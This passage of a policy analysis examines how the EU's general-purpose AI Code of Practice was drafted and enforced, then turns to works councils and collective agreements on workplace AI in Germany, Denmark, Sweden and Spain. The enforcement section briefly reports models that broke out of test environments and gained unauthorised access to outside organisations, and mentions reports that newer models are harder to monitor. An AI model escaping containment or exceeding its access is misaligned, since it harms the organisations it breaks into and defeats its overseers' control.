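The first draft would have required every signatory to treat six risks as systemic: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale illegal discrimination. Signatories could choose whether to add further risks, such as large-scale privacy violations and other harm to fundamental rights.

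In the third draft, discrimination moved to a list of additional risks that signatories could consider. The compulsory list shrank to four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, and civil society groups objected too.

The final text is a compromise. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out two routes by which a risk can count as systemic. Four specified risks always count. To identify others, the signatory must list possible risks from five broad types, including risks to fundamental rights, examine their nature and sources, and then decide which are systemic.

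Suppose a popular model regularly gives worse advice on benefits to people who write in a minority language. The first draft would have required its provider to assess large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The final code requires the provider to consider the problem but lets it conclude, with reasons, that the problem is not systemic. The provision is weaker than in the first draft but stronger than in the third.

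There is a reasonable argument for the shorter list. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and small, old software can discriminate just as badly as a new model. The Act also has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. However, the definition of systemic risk also includes negative effects on fundamental rights, and the EU has since postponed the rules on hiring to December 2027.

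The protests probably explain why the final text made the procedure compulsory. The reason for the original cut is harder to establish, because the drafts do not show which submissions led to which changes. Large technology firms complained in general that the drafts went beyond the Act, which is consistent with the cut but does not prove that the firms caused it.

### Independent external assessment

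The first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by the AI Office or outside evaluators, as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. It also called for qualified third parties to validate key results, especially where the risk was severe. Safety researchers and civil society groups had pressed for outside testing. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, criticised outside testing in February 2025 as one of the requirements that went beyond the Act.

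The code kept the duty to use independent evaluators, but with two exemptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), qualified independent evaluators must assess a model for systemic risk unless the company has already shown a comparable model to be safe, or cannot find evaluators despite reasonable efforts. The company must give these evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safety restrictions, so letting them chat with the finished product is not enough.

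The exemption for comparable models matters most, because developers release new versions often and many differ only moderately from the last. To make the comparison, a provider must know how the earlier model performed and how it was built. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a reference article, points out that companies usually have that information only about their own models. OpenAI could compare a new model with its previous one, but a newcomer could hardly ever claim the exemption unless an open model served as the comparison.

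The other exemption, for companies that find no suitable outside testers, has a practical basis because few organisations can test the most advanced models. But it weakens companies' incentive to pay for more such organisations. Unless the AI Office examines whether a company searched seriously for testers, the company can offer unattractive terms, receive no suitable applications and skip outside testing.

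### Reporting serious incidents

Incident reporting became more exact during the drafting. The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", a phrase open to argument. The final code gives deadlines for the first report, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
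|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Samwald and colleagues added two provisions that make the duty to report incidents easier to carry out. Companies commit to keeping records in advance, because evidence can disappear before anyone notices an incident. Under the code, a report is also not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for a company's lawyers to advise silence.

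The Act's wording seems to explain much of what happened to the three provisions, because companies could more easily argue that the code went too far where a provision had a weaker legal basis. The Act requires incident reports, so the drafters only had to fill in the details. It mentions fundamental rights in a definition but does not specify which harms to those rights count as systemic. It requires providers to evaluate their models but mentions external testing only as one option.

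### The charge of privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that tracks lobbying, criticised the process in *Coded for privileged access* (April 2025). They mainly objected to the workshops, in which model providers could discuss the text directly with the chairs. Most other participants attended large online meetings, where they typed questions into a polling tool and voted for the ones they wanted answered. The two organisations concluded that large American companies had used this access to weaken the rules.

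In June 2025, Paul Nemitz, a lawyer who spent much of his career at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, made a related complaint in the online magazine *Tech Policy Press*. They argued that American firms were getting privileged access in the closing phase and weakening the code. By then, participants outside the companies had not seen a new public draft for three months.

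The Commission maintained that everyone had been able to contribute. Another reply is that the drafters needed detailed conversations with the providers, who know how their models work and would have to carry out the code. But those conversations did not require exclusive meetings, since a few evaluators, academics and consumer groups could have attended the same workshops and contradicted the companies there, as the Commission's officials and other participants did in the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. The providers' access also did not always bring them influence, since incident reporting became stricter despite the workshops and the rights provision was partly strengthened again after the third draft.

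Companies meanwhile complained that the code was too strict. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in February 2025 that its requirements were unworkable. In April the United States mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. In July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act. A week or so later, Mistral announced it would sign the code, which suggests the request for a delay was partly a bargaining position.

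Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Google signed the whole code but warned that it could slow down AI in Europe. These complaints do not show that the code is strict, since a firm has reason to complain about any rule it might still soften. Meta's refusal is stronger evidence, because the company gave something up by refusing.

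### What signing changes

The legal duties apply whether or not a company signs the code, but signing changes how it proves that it complies. A signatory can point to the code, while other companies must demonstrate compliance by their own methods. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more certainty, but the code has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office can still find a signatory in breach.

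According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission's guidelines offer signatories of the code greater trust, while non-signatories should expect more, and more detailed, requests for information. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A firm that refuses the code must still comply with the law. In terms of the earlier inequality, its main question is therefore whether the code or its own method is the cheaper way to comply.

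The European Commission listed 21 full signatories to the code in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and at least nine European companies, such as Mistral, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA. None of the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, had signed. The list had 28 names in April 2026. By September, eight of those were gone, including Accexible, Lawise and Humane Technology, and one had been added. The Commission gave no reason on the page. Most of the firms that left the list were little known, so the change does not affect the code's coverage of frontier developers.

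### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Christoph describes three powers that the Commission can use in sequence. It can demand documents and information, then evaluate a model with access that can extend to the source code, and finally order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. A company under examination can also offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Such a deal would bring bargaining back at the enforcement stage, but only between the Commission and the company.

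The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer for model providers. It asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions, and it also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

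By then, the AI Office had two specific incidents to investigate. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to get their models under control and mentioned the power to recall them. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall over specific incidents.

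OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the Office was asking about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, to discuss models that had escaped control. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that further questions concerned the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also wanted to know about reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

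*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Both companies had signed the code, so signing has not exempted them from questions.

The companies may have a legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Some lawyers therefore doubt that the Act applies. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still show a failure to assess risks. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but whether a test that reaches the real world by accident counts as such testing is debatable.

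The code goes further on this point than the Act does under the narrow reading. Its signatories accept that they should assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. If the lawyers are right, OpenAI and Anthropic have recognised a responsibility in the code that the Commission may be unable to enforce with a fine.

Staffing is another constraint. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports, citing the Commission, that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. Even so, the AI Office is much better equipped than the one small office in the French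 labour ministry that dealt with hazards like asbestos.

Political pressure may matter more than staffing. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and warned of serious consequences. Most companies the safety chapter affects are American, so any large fine under the AI Act would probably bring the same response.

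### Small and European developers

The code's strictest duties fall on established firms. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which costs far more than most start-ups can afford. A typical small European developer has to follow only the chapters on transparency and copyright. The drafters also recognised that smaller companies may need simplified ways to comply.

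The transparency rules can help small firms, many of which build products on other companies' models and need to know what those models can and cannot do. Not all small firms want light regulation. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, criticised Europe's "silence" after the attack on Hugging Face.

The burden is heavier for a European company trying to catch up with the leaders. Once it trains a model above the threshold, it needs a safety framework, an evaluation team and outside testers, and the costs of these are largely fixed. It also cannot use the exemption for comparable models as easily as a rival that has already released several.

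The maximum fine is relatively higher for small companies too. Christoph gives the limit as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

0.03 × €500 million = €15 million

For companies with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover. A company with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 30 per cent of its turnover. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it would be unlikely to impose the maximum on a small company, but a lawyer advising that company would have to mention it.

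Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Only companies already in the market can use this transition period, but it helps them less than the exemption for existing high-risk systems does, because developers replace their leading models within months.

### Judging the code

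The code is more specific about procedure than about how much risk is acceptable. Companies must consider four named risks, report incidents within set deadlines and review their safety framework at least once a year while their model is on the market. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. But each signatory writes its own framework and sets its own criteria for when a risk is acceptable. Inspectors can check whether a company met those criteria, but whether the criteria were strict enough is open to dispute.

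The Act covers every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including Meta and the Chinese developers, but the code covers only its signatories, so the AI Office has to judge the other companies case by case. Models under development are the larger gap, because it is unsettled whether the Act applies during testing, when the incidents of 2026 happened.

Checks by the AI Office and outside evaluators make oversight of general-purpose models stronger on paper than the self-assessment that most high-risk systems will undergo, but in practice much still depends on what companies report. Three non-profits, The Future Society, Pour Demain and CeSIA, made this point in an open letter that Uuk describes, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results.

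The Commission can impose large fines under these rules. It had not fined any company by early December 2026, four months after this power took effect, so it is too early to tell whether it will.

Withdrawing or rewriting the code would attract attention, since the text is public and many organisations follow it closely. The companies' own frameworks are the weak point. A signatory may change its framework if it explains the change in a log and gives the AI Office the full text within five business days. The public does not have the same right to the full text, so a company could loosen a safety threshold without most outsiders noticing.

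On the entrenchment test, the process favoured established developers more than the rules do. The Commission appointed the drafters and opened the plenary to almost anyone, but model providers had meetings that no one else could attend. Unions and people a model might harm had no reserved place at any stage. The rules put the largest burden on the largest firms, with exceptions for companies that want to challenge them at the frontier.

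Outsiders may be in a weaker position when the EU revises the code. A developer that enters the market can join the Signatory Taskforce by signing the code, but a union, a patients' group or an academic evaluator has no model to sign for and will have to rely on the Commission to hold another open consultation.

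## Works councils and collective agreements on AI in Germany, Denmark and Sweden

Employee representatives, especially in Germany, have far more say over how employers use AI than they had over the EU's technical standards or code of practice. Staff in many German workplaces elect a works council, and the employer needs its consent for some kinds of software. If the two sides cannot agree, an arbitration panel decides. In Denmark and Sweden, unions and employers' associations are sceptical of new laws on AI and would rather negotiate the rules themselves.

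In all three countries, the state leaves much of the content of AI agreements to employers and worker representatives. It mainly sets rules on who may negotiate and about what, and in Germany also on how to resolve a deadlock.

### Which AI systems need the works council's consent

The German rules are in a statute available in English as the Federal Ministry of Justice's *Works Constitution Act* (2001). Employees can elect a works council in any establishment with at least five permanent staff. The council's rights range from hearing about a plan to blocking it:

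| Employer's plan | Right of the works council | If the sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| AI in any work process | Information and discussion in good time | The employer decides |
| Software that can monitor staff | Consent | A conciliation committee decides |
| Measures that carry out health and safety law | Consent | A conciliation committee decides |
| General criteria for assessing staff | Consent | A conciliation committee decides |
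| Guidelines for hiring, transfers or dismissals | Consent | A conciliation committee decides |

The right over monitoring software covers the most AI systems. The statute refers to technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees", but the Federal Labour Court requires only that a device be suitable for monitoring, according to the law firm Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021). An employer therefore cannot avoid the negotiation by promising not to look at the data.

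Even an AI office assistant can meet this test. *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, by the law firm CMS, gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot writing meeting minutes, which record who said what and so let other people trace an employee's behaviour. The works council's right over selection guidelines is narrower. According to Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026), it can cover a tool that filters employees for redundancy, but usually not an assistant that only answers questions or drafts text.

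The AI Act also requires employers to inform employee representatives before putting a high-risk system into use at work. It does not give the representatives a right to refuse the system, and the EU has postponed this duty, along with other high-risk duties, to December 2027.

### The expert that the 2021 reform added

The German parliament approved the Works Council Modernisation Act in May 2021. The law made clear that employers must inform works councils about the use of AI in new work processes. It also extended the councils' rights over selection guidelines to guidelines drafted with the help of AI.

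The most practical change made it easier for works councils to get expert advice. They could already call in an outside expert at the employer's expense, but they had to show that they needed one. The law now presumes this need whenever a council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The council and the employer must still agree on details such as the choice of expert and the cost, so a reluctant employer can cause delay.

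An expert who works for the works council can contradict the employer's account of an AI system. French unions on the asbestos committee had no comparable help. But experts must keep business secrets and can only examine what the employer is able to show them.

The federal law on staff councils in public offices contains no similar provisions on AI. Some observers want parliament to add them, but Zöllner (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb*, questions whether public employees have less say without them.

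### How a conciliation committee decides

Suppose a call centre wants software that scores every call, and the works council objects to the scoring. The council may not organise a strike, because Germany's Works Constitution Act forbids industrial action between the council and the employer. Either side can instead take the dispute to a conciliation committee.

The employer and the council each appoint the same number of members, and they choose an independent chair together. If they cannot agree on a chair, the labour court appoints one. The members first vote without the chair. If the vote is tied, they resume the discussion and vote again with the chair, whose vote decides. If one side stays away, the chair and the members who attend can decide without it.

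The committee must weigh the interests of the business and the employees, and its written award replaces an agreement. Either side has two weeks to ask the labour court to overturn the award for exceeding the committee's powers. The employer pays for the proceedings.

This procedure changes the earlier condition for accepting a duty, c < p × L. A rule is almost certain if the talks fail, so p is close to 1, and L is now the expected cost of the committee's award. The employer also pays k for the proceedings and loses d while it waits to use the software. It accepts a deal when

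c < L + k + d

If L is 5, k is 1 and d is 3, the employer will accept terms that cost up to 9, which is more than the award it expects. It will also not accept terms that cost more than the software is worth to it, because it can drop the plan. A works council therefore has the most bargaining power over software that the employer needs urgently.

In establishments with up to 500 employees, only the employer can take a dispute over selection guidelines to the committee. The works council can therefore block guidelines it dislikes, but it cannot force the employer to adopt any.

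### The Hamburg ChatGPT ruling

A 2024 case shows a limit on the works council's right to consent. An international manufacturer of medical technology let employees use ChatGPT and similar tools at work. Use was voluntary and required private accounts, which employees paid for themselves. The company published guidelines on its intranet. According to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), the works council asked the Hamburg labour court for a temporary injunction to ban the tools and make the company take down the material.

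The court refused on 16 January 2024. The law firm Bird & Bird explains that the court saw no risk of employer surveillance because employees used the tools voluntarily and only through a web browser. The court also rejected the council's claims under the rules on employee conduct and health protection, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council*.

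If the company had bought its own accounts and could read the usage records, the monitoring right would probably have applied. The ruling therefore gives employers a reason to prefer private accounts, although these make it harder to control confidential data that staff paste into a chatbot. The council had a right to information about AI in work processes, but could not use it to make the company negotiate the guidelines. The ruling came from a court of first instance in urgent proceedings, so other courts may decide differently.

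### What German agreements contain

Employers and works councils usually record their deal in a works agreement. Both sides sign it, the employer must display it in the workplace, and it binds the employer directly. An employee can give up a right under the agreement only if the council consents.

The *Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2026), a model agreement from the Bavarian employers' association vbw, covers all employees except senior executives. Under it, the employer informs the works council when introducing AI. The agreement uses the AI Act's definition of an AI system, which may exclude simple software that ranks employees by a fixed formula. The works council's statutory right over monitoring software would still apply to such software.

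A works agreement on an AI meeting assistant might list which meetings the assistant may record and who can read the transcripts, set a date for deleting them, and forbid managers to use them in appraisals. An inspector or judge could easily check whether the employer followed each rule.

The published examples are often more general. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025) describes an agreement between IBM and its group works council on the conditions for introducing, running and expanding IT systems, including AI. Deutsche Telekom and its group works council signed a manifesto under which AI must not harm employees' safety, health or fundamental rights. This promise is so broad that it is hard to tell when the company would have broken it. At a German telecoms company, works council agreements require management to consult the council before buying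 new technology and to outline its digitalisation plans for the next two years.

Unions can add to these rights through collective agreements, which usually cover a whole industry. In 2021, metal and electrical employers in North Rhine-Westphalia agreed that works councils could open talks about future production, staffing and skills before a crisis. A council could use the agreement to discuss AI early, although it was not specifically about AI.

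### Danish collective agreements

In Denmark most workplace rules come from collective agreements, and employee representatives discuss new technology with management in cooperation committees. *It takes two to code* (Molina, Butollo and colleagues, 2023) reports that these committees are mandatory in private companies with a collective agreement and at least 35 employees, in central government offices with at least 25, and in local and regional authorities of any size. Every workplace with ten or more employees also needs a health and safety representative. Management must involve employees when it introduces new technology, but the committees do not give employees a veto like that of German works councils.

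The Danish agreement that deals most directly with algorithms covers a small company. In 2024 Hilfr, a platform for booking cleaners, signed the Hilfr2 agreement with 3F, Denmark's largest union. According to Eurofound, it has four main terms:

- All cleaners on the platform are employees, whereas an earlier agreement had allowed some to work as self-employed.
- Hilfr takes full responsibility for decisions its algorithms make, such as assigning jobs or rating cleaners, and must explain and justify them.
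- Cleaners can challenge those decisions through the ordinary Danish system for labour disputes.
- The platform carries a link to an online "clubhouse" run by 3F, where cleaners can get advice, elect representatives and talk without the employer watching.

These terms make Hilfr responsible to workers for decisions its algorithm makes, whereas the German rules leave responsibility for such decisions partly open.

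The Danish Chamber of Commerce, acting for the food delivery company Just Eat, reached a sectoral agreement with 3F for 2021 to 2023 that included rules on digital devices and the tracking of couriers. But when Molina and colleagues wrote, Just Eat was the only company that had joined, and the agreement covered only some of its couriers. A collective agreement in financial technology hardly mentioned algorithmic management, although AI was fairly common in that industry.

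### Swedish negotiation and tripartite talks

Swedish employers and unions share the Danish preference for negotiation. *Social Partner Responses to AI in Denmark and Sweden* (2024), from the University of Copenhagen research centre FAOS, summarises an article by Anna Ilsøe, Trine Larsen and colleagues that attributes the difference between the two countries to their histories. Sweden has relied more on tripartite commissions to discuss digitalisation and gives labour law a larger role, while Danish unions and employers have settled more through collective agreements. Unions and employers in both countries criticised the EU's AI Act and Platform Work Directive for regulating matters they would rather negotiate.

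Under Sweden's Co-Determination Act of 1976, an employer with a collective agreement must negotiate with the union before it decides on a major change to the business, and introducing AI can count as one. If local and then national talks fail, the employer may go ahead, so the union generally has to persuade the employer, whereas a German works council can take a dispute over monitoring software to a conciliation committee.

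Sweden's transition agreement of 2022 was a tripartite bargain. Employers gained more freedom to choose whom to keep in a redundancy, and employees gained better support for retraining. The state passed a law under which an experienced worker can study for up to 44 weeks while receiving up to 80 per cent of earlier pay, subject to a ceiling. This helps people whose jobs AI changes or removes, but it does not require employers to make the AI software safe.

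In *The impact of AI on working life*, Hedin, Fredriksson and Brunell (2026) reviewed 1,280 abstracts and interviewed twelve experts for the Nordic Council of Ministers. They found that Nordic governments had mostly adopted AI strategies instead of laws. They also noted that researchers don't yet know whether Nordic bargaining institutions play any role when employers introduce AI, or what workers gain if they do.

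### How many agreements cover AI

Collective agreements on AI are still rare in Europe. A report by the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which Eurofound summarises, analysed 31 agreements that mention AI and surveyed service-sector unions in 32 countries. Only 20 per cent of the unions had a company or sector agreement that addressed AI, while 42 per cent were discussing or negotiating the subject. These percentages do not measure how many employees are protected. In Germany, another study by the foundation, from 2024, found eight collective agreements with clauses on AI.

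Official Spanish figures for 2023 show that 110 of 1,773 collective agreements regulated the introduction of new technologies, and the number that dealt with AI specifically may be smaller. In France, researchers found 242 company agreements that mention AI, and the share of agreements mentioning it doubled between 2018 and 2023. These mentions can be as limited as a promise of training.

Molina and colleagues compared Denmark, Germany, Hungary and Spain, and found that each country mostly extended its existing institutions to AI. Germany relied on works councils and Denmark on negotiated rules. The Spanish state took a more active part and required platforms to inform workers about algorithms. Hungary, where unions are weak, had no specific binding rules on AI at work. The comparison helps explain who makes the rules in each country, but it does not measure whether workers are safer in one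 country than in another.

### An experiment in three German firms

The OECD, a research and policy organisation of mostly rich countries, has tested whether consultation can help both workers and employers. Milanez's *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in three German manufacturing firms. Employees took part in a simulation of a system that manages work by algorithm, and the researchers varied its design in ways that affected productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed the design.

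Participants in the simulation agreed on a version that they judged would keep the firm's productivity gains and improve the quality of the jobs. The result shows that the two aims need not conflict, but it depends on the participants' own judgement, and people in a simulation do not face real deadlines, redundancies or managers under pressure to cut costs. Milanez calls for tests with more participants, in other industries and countries.

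The experiment also provides little evidence about the works council's legal power, because it tested consultation. A manager who consults voluntarily might have looked for a fair design anyway, while the right to refuse matters most with managers who would not.

### Surveys of workers and firms

The OECD has surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance in seven countries, including Germany. Cazes (2023) reports in *Social dialogue and collective bargaining in the age of artificial intelligence* that firms in Germany and the United Kingdom were typically about twice as likely as American firms to consult employees about new technology. Workers who used AI were 9 percentage points more likely to say that it had improved their health and safety if their company consulted workers or their representatives.

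Cazes warns that consultation may not be the cause. People may think better of a system because they were asked for an opinion, even if nothing about it changed. Well-run firms may also be more likely both to consult workers and to choose good software.

Another analysis used a 2019 survey of 45,420 workplaces in 33 European countries to compare the working conditions associated with AI in workplaces with and without employee representation. The reduction in heavy lifting associated with AI was 3 percentage points larger in workplaces with a works council and 4 points larger in those with a health and safety representative or committee. Workplaces with works councils also had a lower risk of long hours. But the survey did not ask about AI directly, so the analysis counted robots, wearable devices and some monitoring software as AI. The data came from a single year, so Cazes could not rule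 out reverse causality.

Legal rights do not guarantee that a works council takes part in decisions about AI. In a 2019 survey by the German union ver.di, also cited by Cazes, almost two thirds of employee representative bodies had no part in planning or introducing AI projects, and a third did not know whether their employer used AI. The survey predates the 2021 reform. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a research project on German works councils, still describes the influence of employee representation on firms' use of AI as largely unstudied.

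### Firms without a works council

A German workplace gets a works council only if somebody organises an election. Fewer than one in ten eligible private establishments have one, mostly the larger ones. In workplaces without a council, employees have no collective right to refuse monitoring software, although data protection and health and safety law still apply.

Small firms are a significant part of the problem. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, cite an October 2026 survey in which 42 per cent of small, medium-sized and slightly larger EU companies used AI or algorithmic management. Of the companies surveyed, 36 per cent reported using it to monitor performance.

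A works council may also lack the skills to influence a system it formally has rights over. The research project INCODING studied a German industrial company and a food delivery service, and found that neither works council could analyse or shape the technology. At the delivery service, the council believed managers were informally using the app's data to discipline riders, which management denied.

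Such data can be detailed. According to Molina and colleagues, the data protection officer of Baden-Württemberg raised concerns in 2021 about the food delivery company Lieferando's Scoober app, which recorded each rider's location every 15 to 20 seconds. The company replied that it needed the data to run the service and did not use them for unauthorised performance checks. Because a public authority intervened, finding the problem did not depend on the works council's technical skill.

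### Software from vendors abroad

Employers buy much of their AI from developers they do not control, many of them American. The works council negotiates with the employer and cannot summon the developer or order it to reveal how a model works. Cazes notes that employers sometimes cannot give representatives the information they need, because the developer has not given it to them. A vendor can also add AI to existing software through an update, and the employer may not treat the update as a new system that requires consultation.

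A works council influences a vendor mainly indirectly, by refusing to let the employer use its product. A large customer such as Deutsche Telekom may then persuade the vendor to switch off a monitoring function or change how long it stores data. A company with 30 employees will usually have to take the product as it is or go without. Aloisi and De Stefano therefore want employers to stay responsible for software they buy and vendors to be accountable for its flaws. They hope the EU will write this into the proposed Quality Jobs Act.

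### Does the consent right slow adoption?

Employers object most to how broad the monitoring test is. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, estimates that 80 per cent of IT applications can reveal something about a user's behaviour or performance. If each of these needs a negotiation, a company may wait months for an ordinary update, and its works council can delay harmless software to win concessions on something else. The k and d in the inequality above represent this burden.

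The evidence on whether works councils prevent the adoption of new technology is mixed. Cazes cites a German study that found less use of automation and digital technology in firms with works councils, but more in firms with councils where much of the work is physically demanding. A Europe-wide study found that employee representation was associated with greater use of robots and data analytics. In German plants, works councils have not held back the adoption of industrial robots, and plants with councils have bought better robots, trained more staff and had faster productivity growth afterwards. However, evidence about robots is a poor guide to how councils affect the adoption of software that changes every few weeks.

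Martin Krzywdzinski of the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin research centre on digitalisation, accepts that consultation can slow a rollout, but in heise's *AI Turbo in Operation* he calls the lost time a worthwhile investment in the company's social sustainability. His argument is reasonable for a system that will assess staff for years, but weaker for a translation tool that happens to log its users. A narrower test, or a standing agreement for low-risk software, could reduce the delay without removing the right.

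### Whether employee representatives can speak for the public

A works council represents a narrow group. The Works Constitution Act obliges it to work with the employer for the good of the employees and the establishment. If a bank introduces AI to assess loan applications, the council can negotiate over whether the bank uses the system to measure its loan officers, but it has no right of consent over how the system treats borrowers.

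The interests of workers and the public sometimes coincide. An app that makes delivery riders rush endangers them and pedestrians, so a limit on its targets protects both. Letting nurses overrule faulty AI recommendations protects patients too. Employees often notice errors first, so an agreement that protects those who report them would also help the public.

In other cases employees and the public want different things. A council may want usage records deleted quickly so that managers cannot monitor staff, while a customer who has been treated unfairly may need those records to prove it. Guidelines on hiring need the council's consent, but job applicants have no vote in its elections, and the council can require the employer to advertise jobs internally.

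Mancur Olson's argument about broad groups gives little reassurance about works councils, because each one represents a single workplace. A national union confederation is broader, but Finnish unions allied with employers on climate policy, and most French confederations sat on the asbestos committee. A works council at a company that develops dangerous models would face the same conflict between safety and jobs if a strict rule threatened jobs there.

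Members of a German works council must not disclose business secrets that the employer has expressly marked as confidential, so a council could not simply publish a vendor's test results to warn other users. German whistleblower law does protect some reports of wrongdoing.

Even a director at the union-aligned Hans Böckler Foundation, who praises works councils' efforts, calls standards set above company level indispensable (Klengel 2026, *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*).

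### The five questions and the entrenchment test at work

Workplace agreements can set very specific rules, such as a deletion date or a ban on using transcripts in appraisals, so both sides can check whether they are followed. Hilfr2 specifies who is responsible for an algorithm's decision, while Deutsche Telekom's manifesto is much vaguer.

The main weakness of these agreements is their limited coverage. They bind only employers that have a works council or a collective agreement, and they influence developers only when those employers refuse to buy a product. They do little to stop a model from helping someone plan a cyberattack.

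The works council is an outside check in that managers do not choose its members. It can demand documents and, in Germany, call on an expert. It is not fully independent, because it relies on the employer for information and its members work for the firm they are checking. Danish and Swedish union representatives have the support of national organisations but often lack a comparable right to stop a system.

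German labour courts can order an employer to stop using a system it introduced without the works council's required consent, and can fine an employer that ignores the order. The maximum fine for a gross breach of the Works Constitution Act is €10,000, which is trivial for a large company, so losing the use of the system is the more serious penalty.

Either side can usually end a German works agreement with three months' notice. On matters where a conciliation committee could impose a rule, the old terms continue until a new agreement replaces them. This does not apply to clauses the employer accepted voluntarily. Employees can read the agreement at work, but it is usually not public.

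On the entrenchment test, the employer and its current employees have seats, but applicants, customers and most outside contractors do not. The employer pays most of the costs, including those of the expert and the conciliation committee. Some of these costs do not depend on the firm's size, though the smallest firms seldom have a works council.

Works council approval may favour established software vendors. Once a council has approved one company's product, a rival has to offer enough to justify another round of negotiation, and a large vendor can supply documents that other councils have already accepted. In Danish food delivery, by contrast, Just Eat accepted rules on tracking its couriers in a collective agreement and so bore costs that competitors outside the agreement avoided.

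## Spain's 2021 agreement on delivery platforms

In Denmark, Just Eat's rivals avoided the rules on tracking couriers by staying outside the collective agreement. Spain tried to prevent this kind of avoidance by law. In March 2021 the government, the two main union confederations and the employers' associations agreed that people who deliver for digital platforms are employees. The state then made the agreement a statute, known as the Rider Law, that binds every platform. Glovo, the Barcelona company with the most riders, still resisted the law for more than three years.

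### The ruling against Glovo

Delivery platforms had treated their riders as independent contractors, who pay their own social security contributions and have no right to paid holidays. In *La larga marcha hacia el trabajo formal* (2022), the labour lawyer Antonio Baylos explains that some riders sued for unfair dismissal after a platform disconnected them, while labour inspectors brought cases over unpaid contributions. The first judgments were split, but most later ones favoured the riders.

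On 25 September 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that a Glovo rider was an employee. Riders could choose their hours and routes, but Glovo set the delivery deadlines, tracked riders by GPS, used customers' ratings and could penalise those who broke its conditions. It also fixed the price and paid the riders itself.

The platforms responded by rewriting their contracts so they could argue that the court had judged a different arrangement. Riders would then have had to prove their status in court again.

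### Who negotiated, and what they wanted

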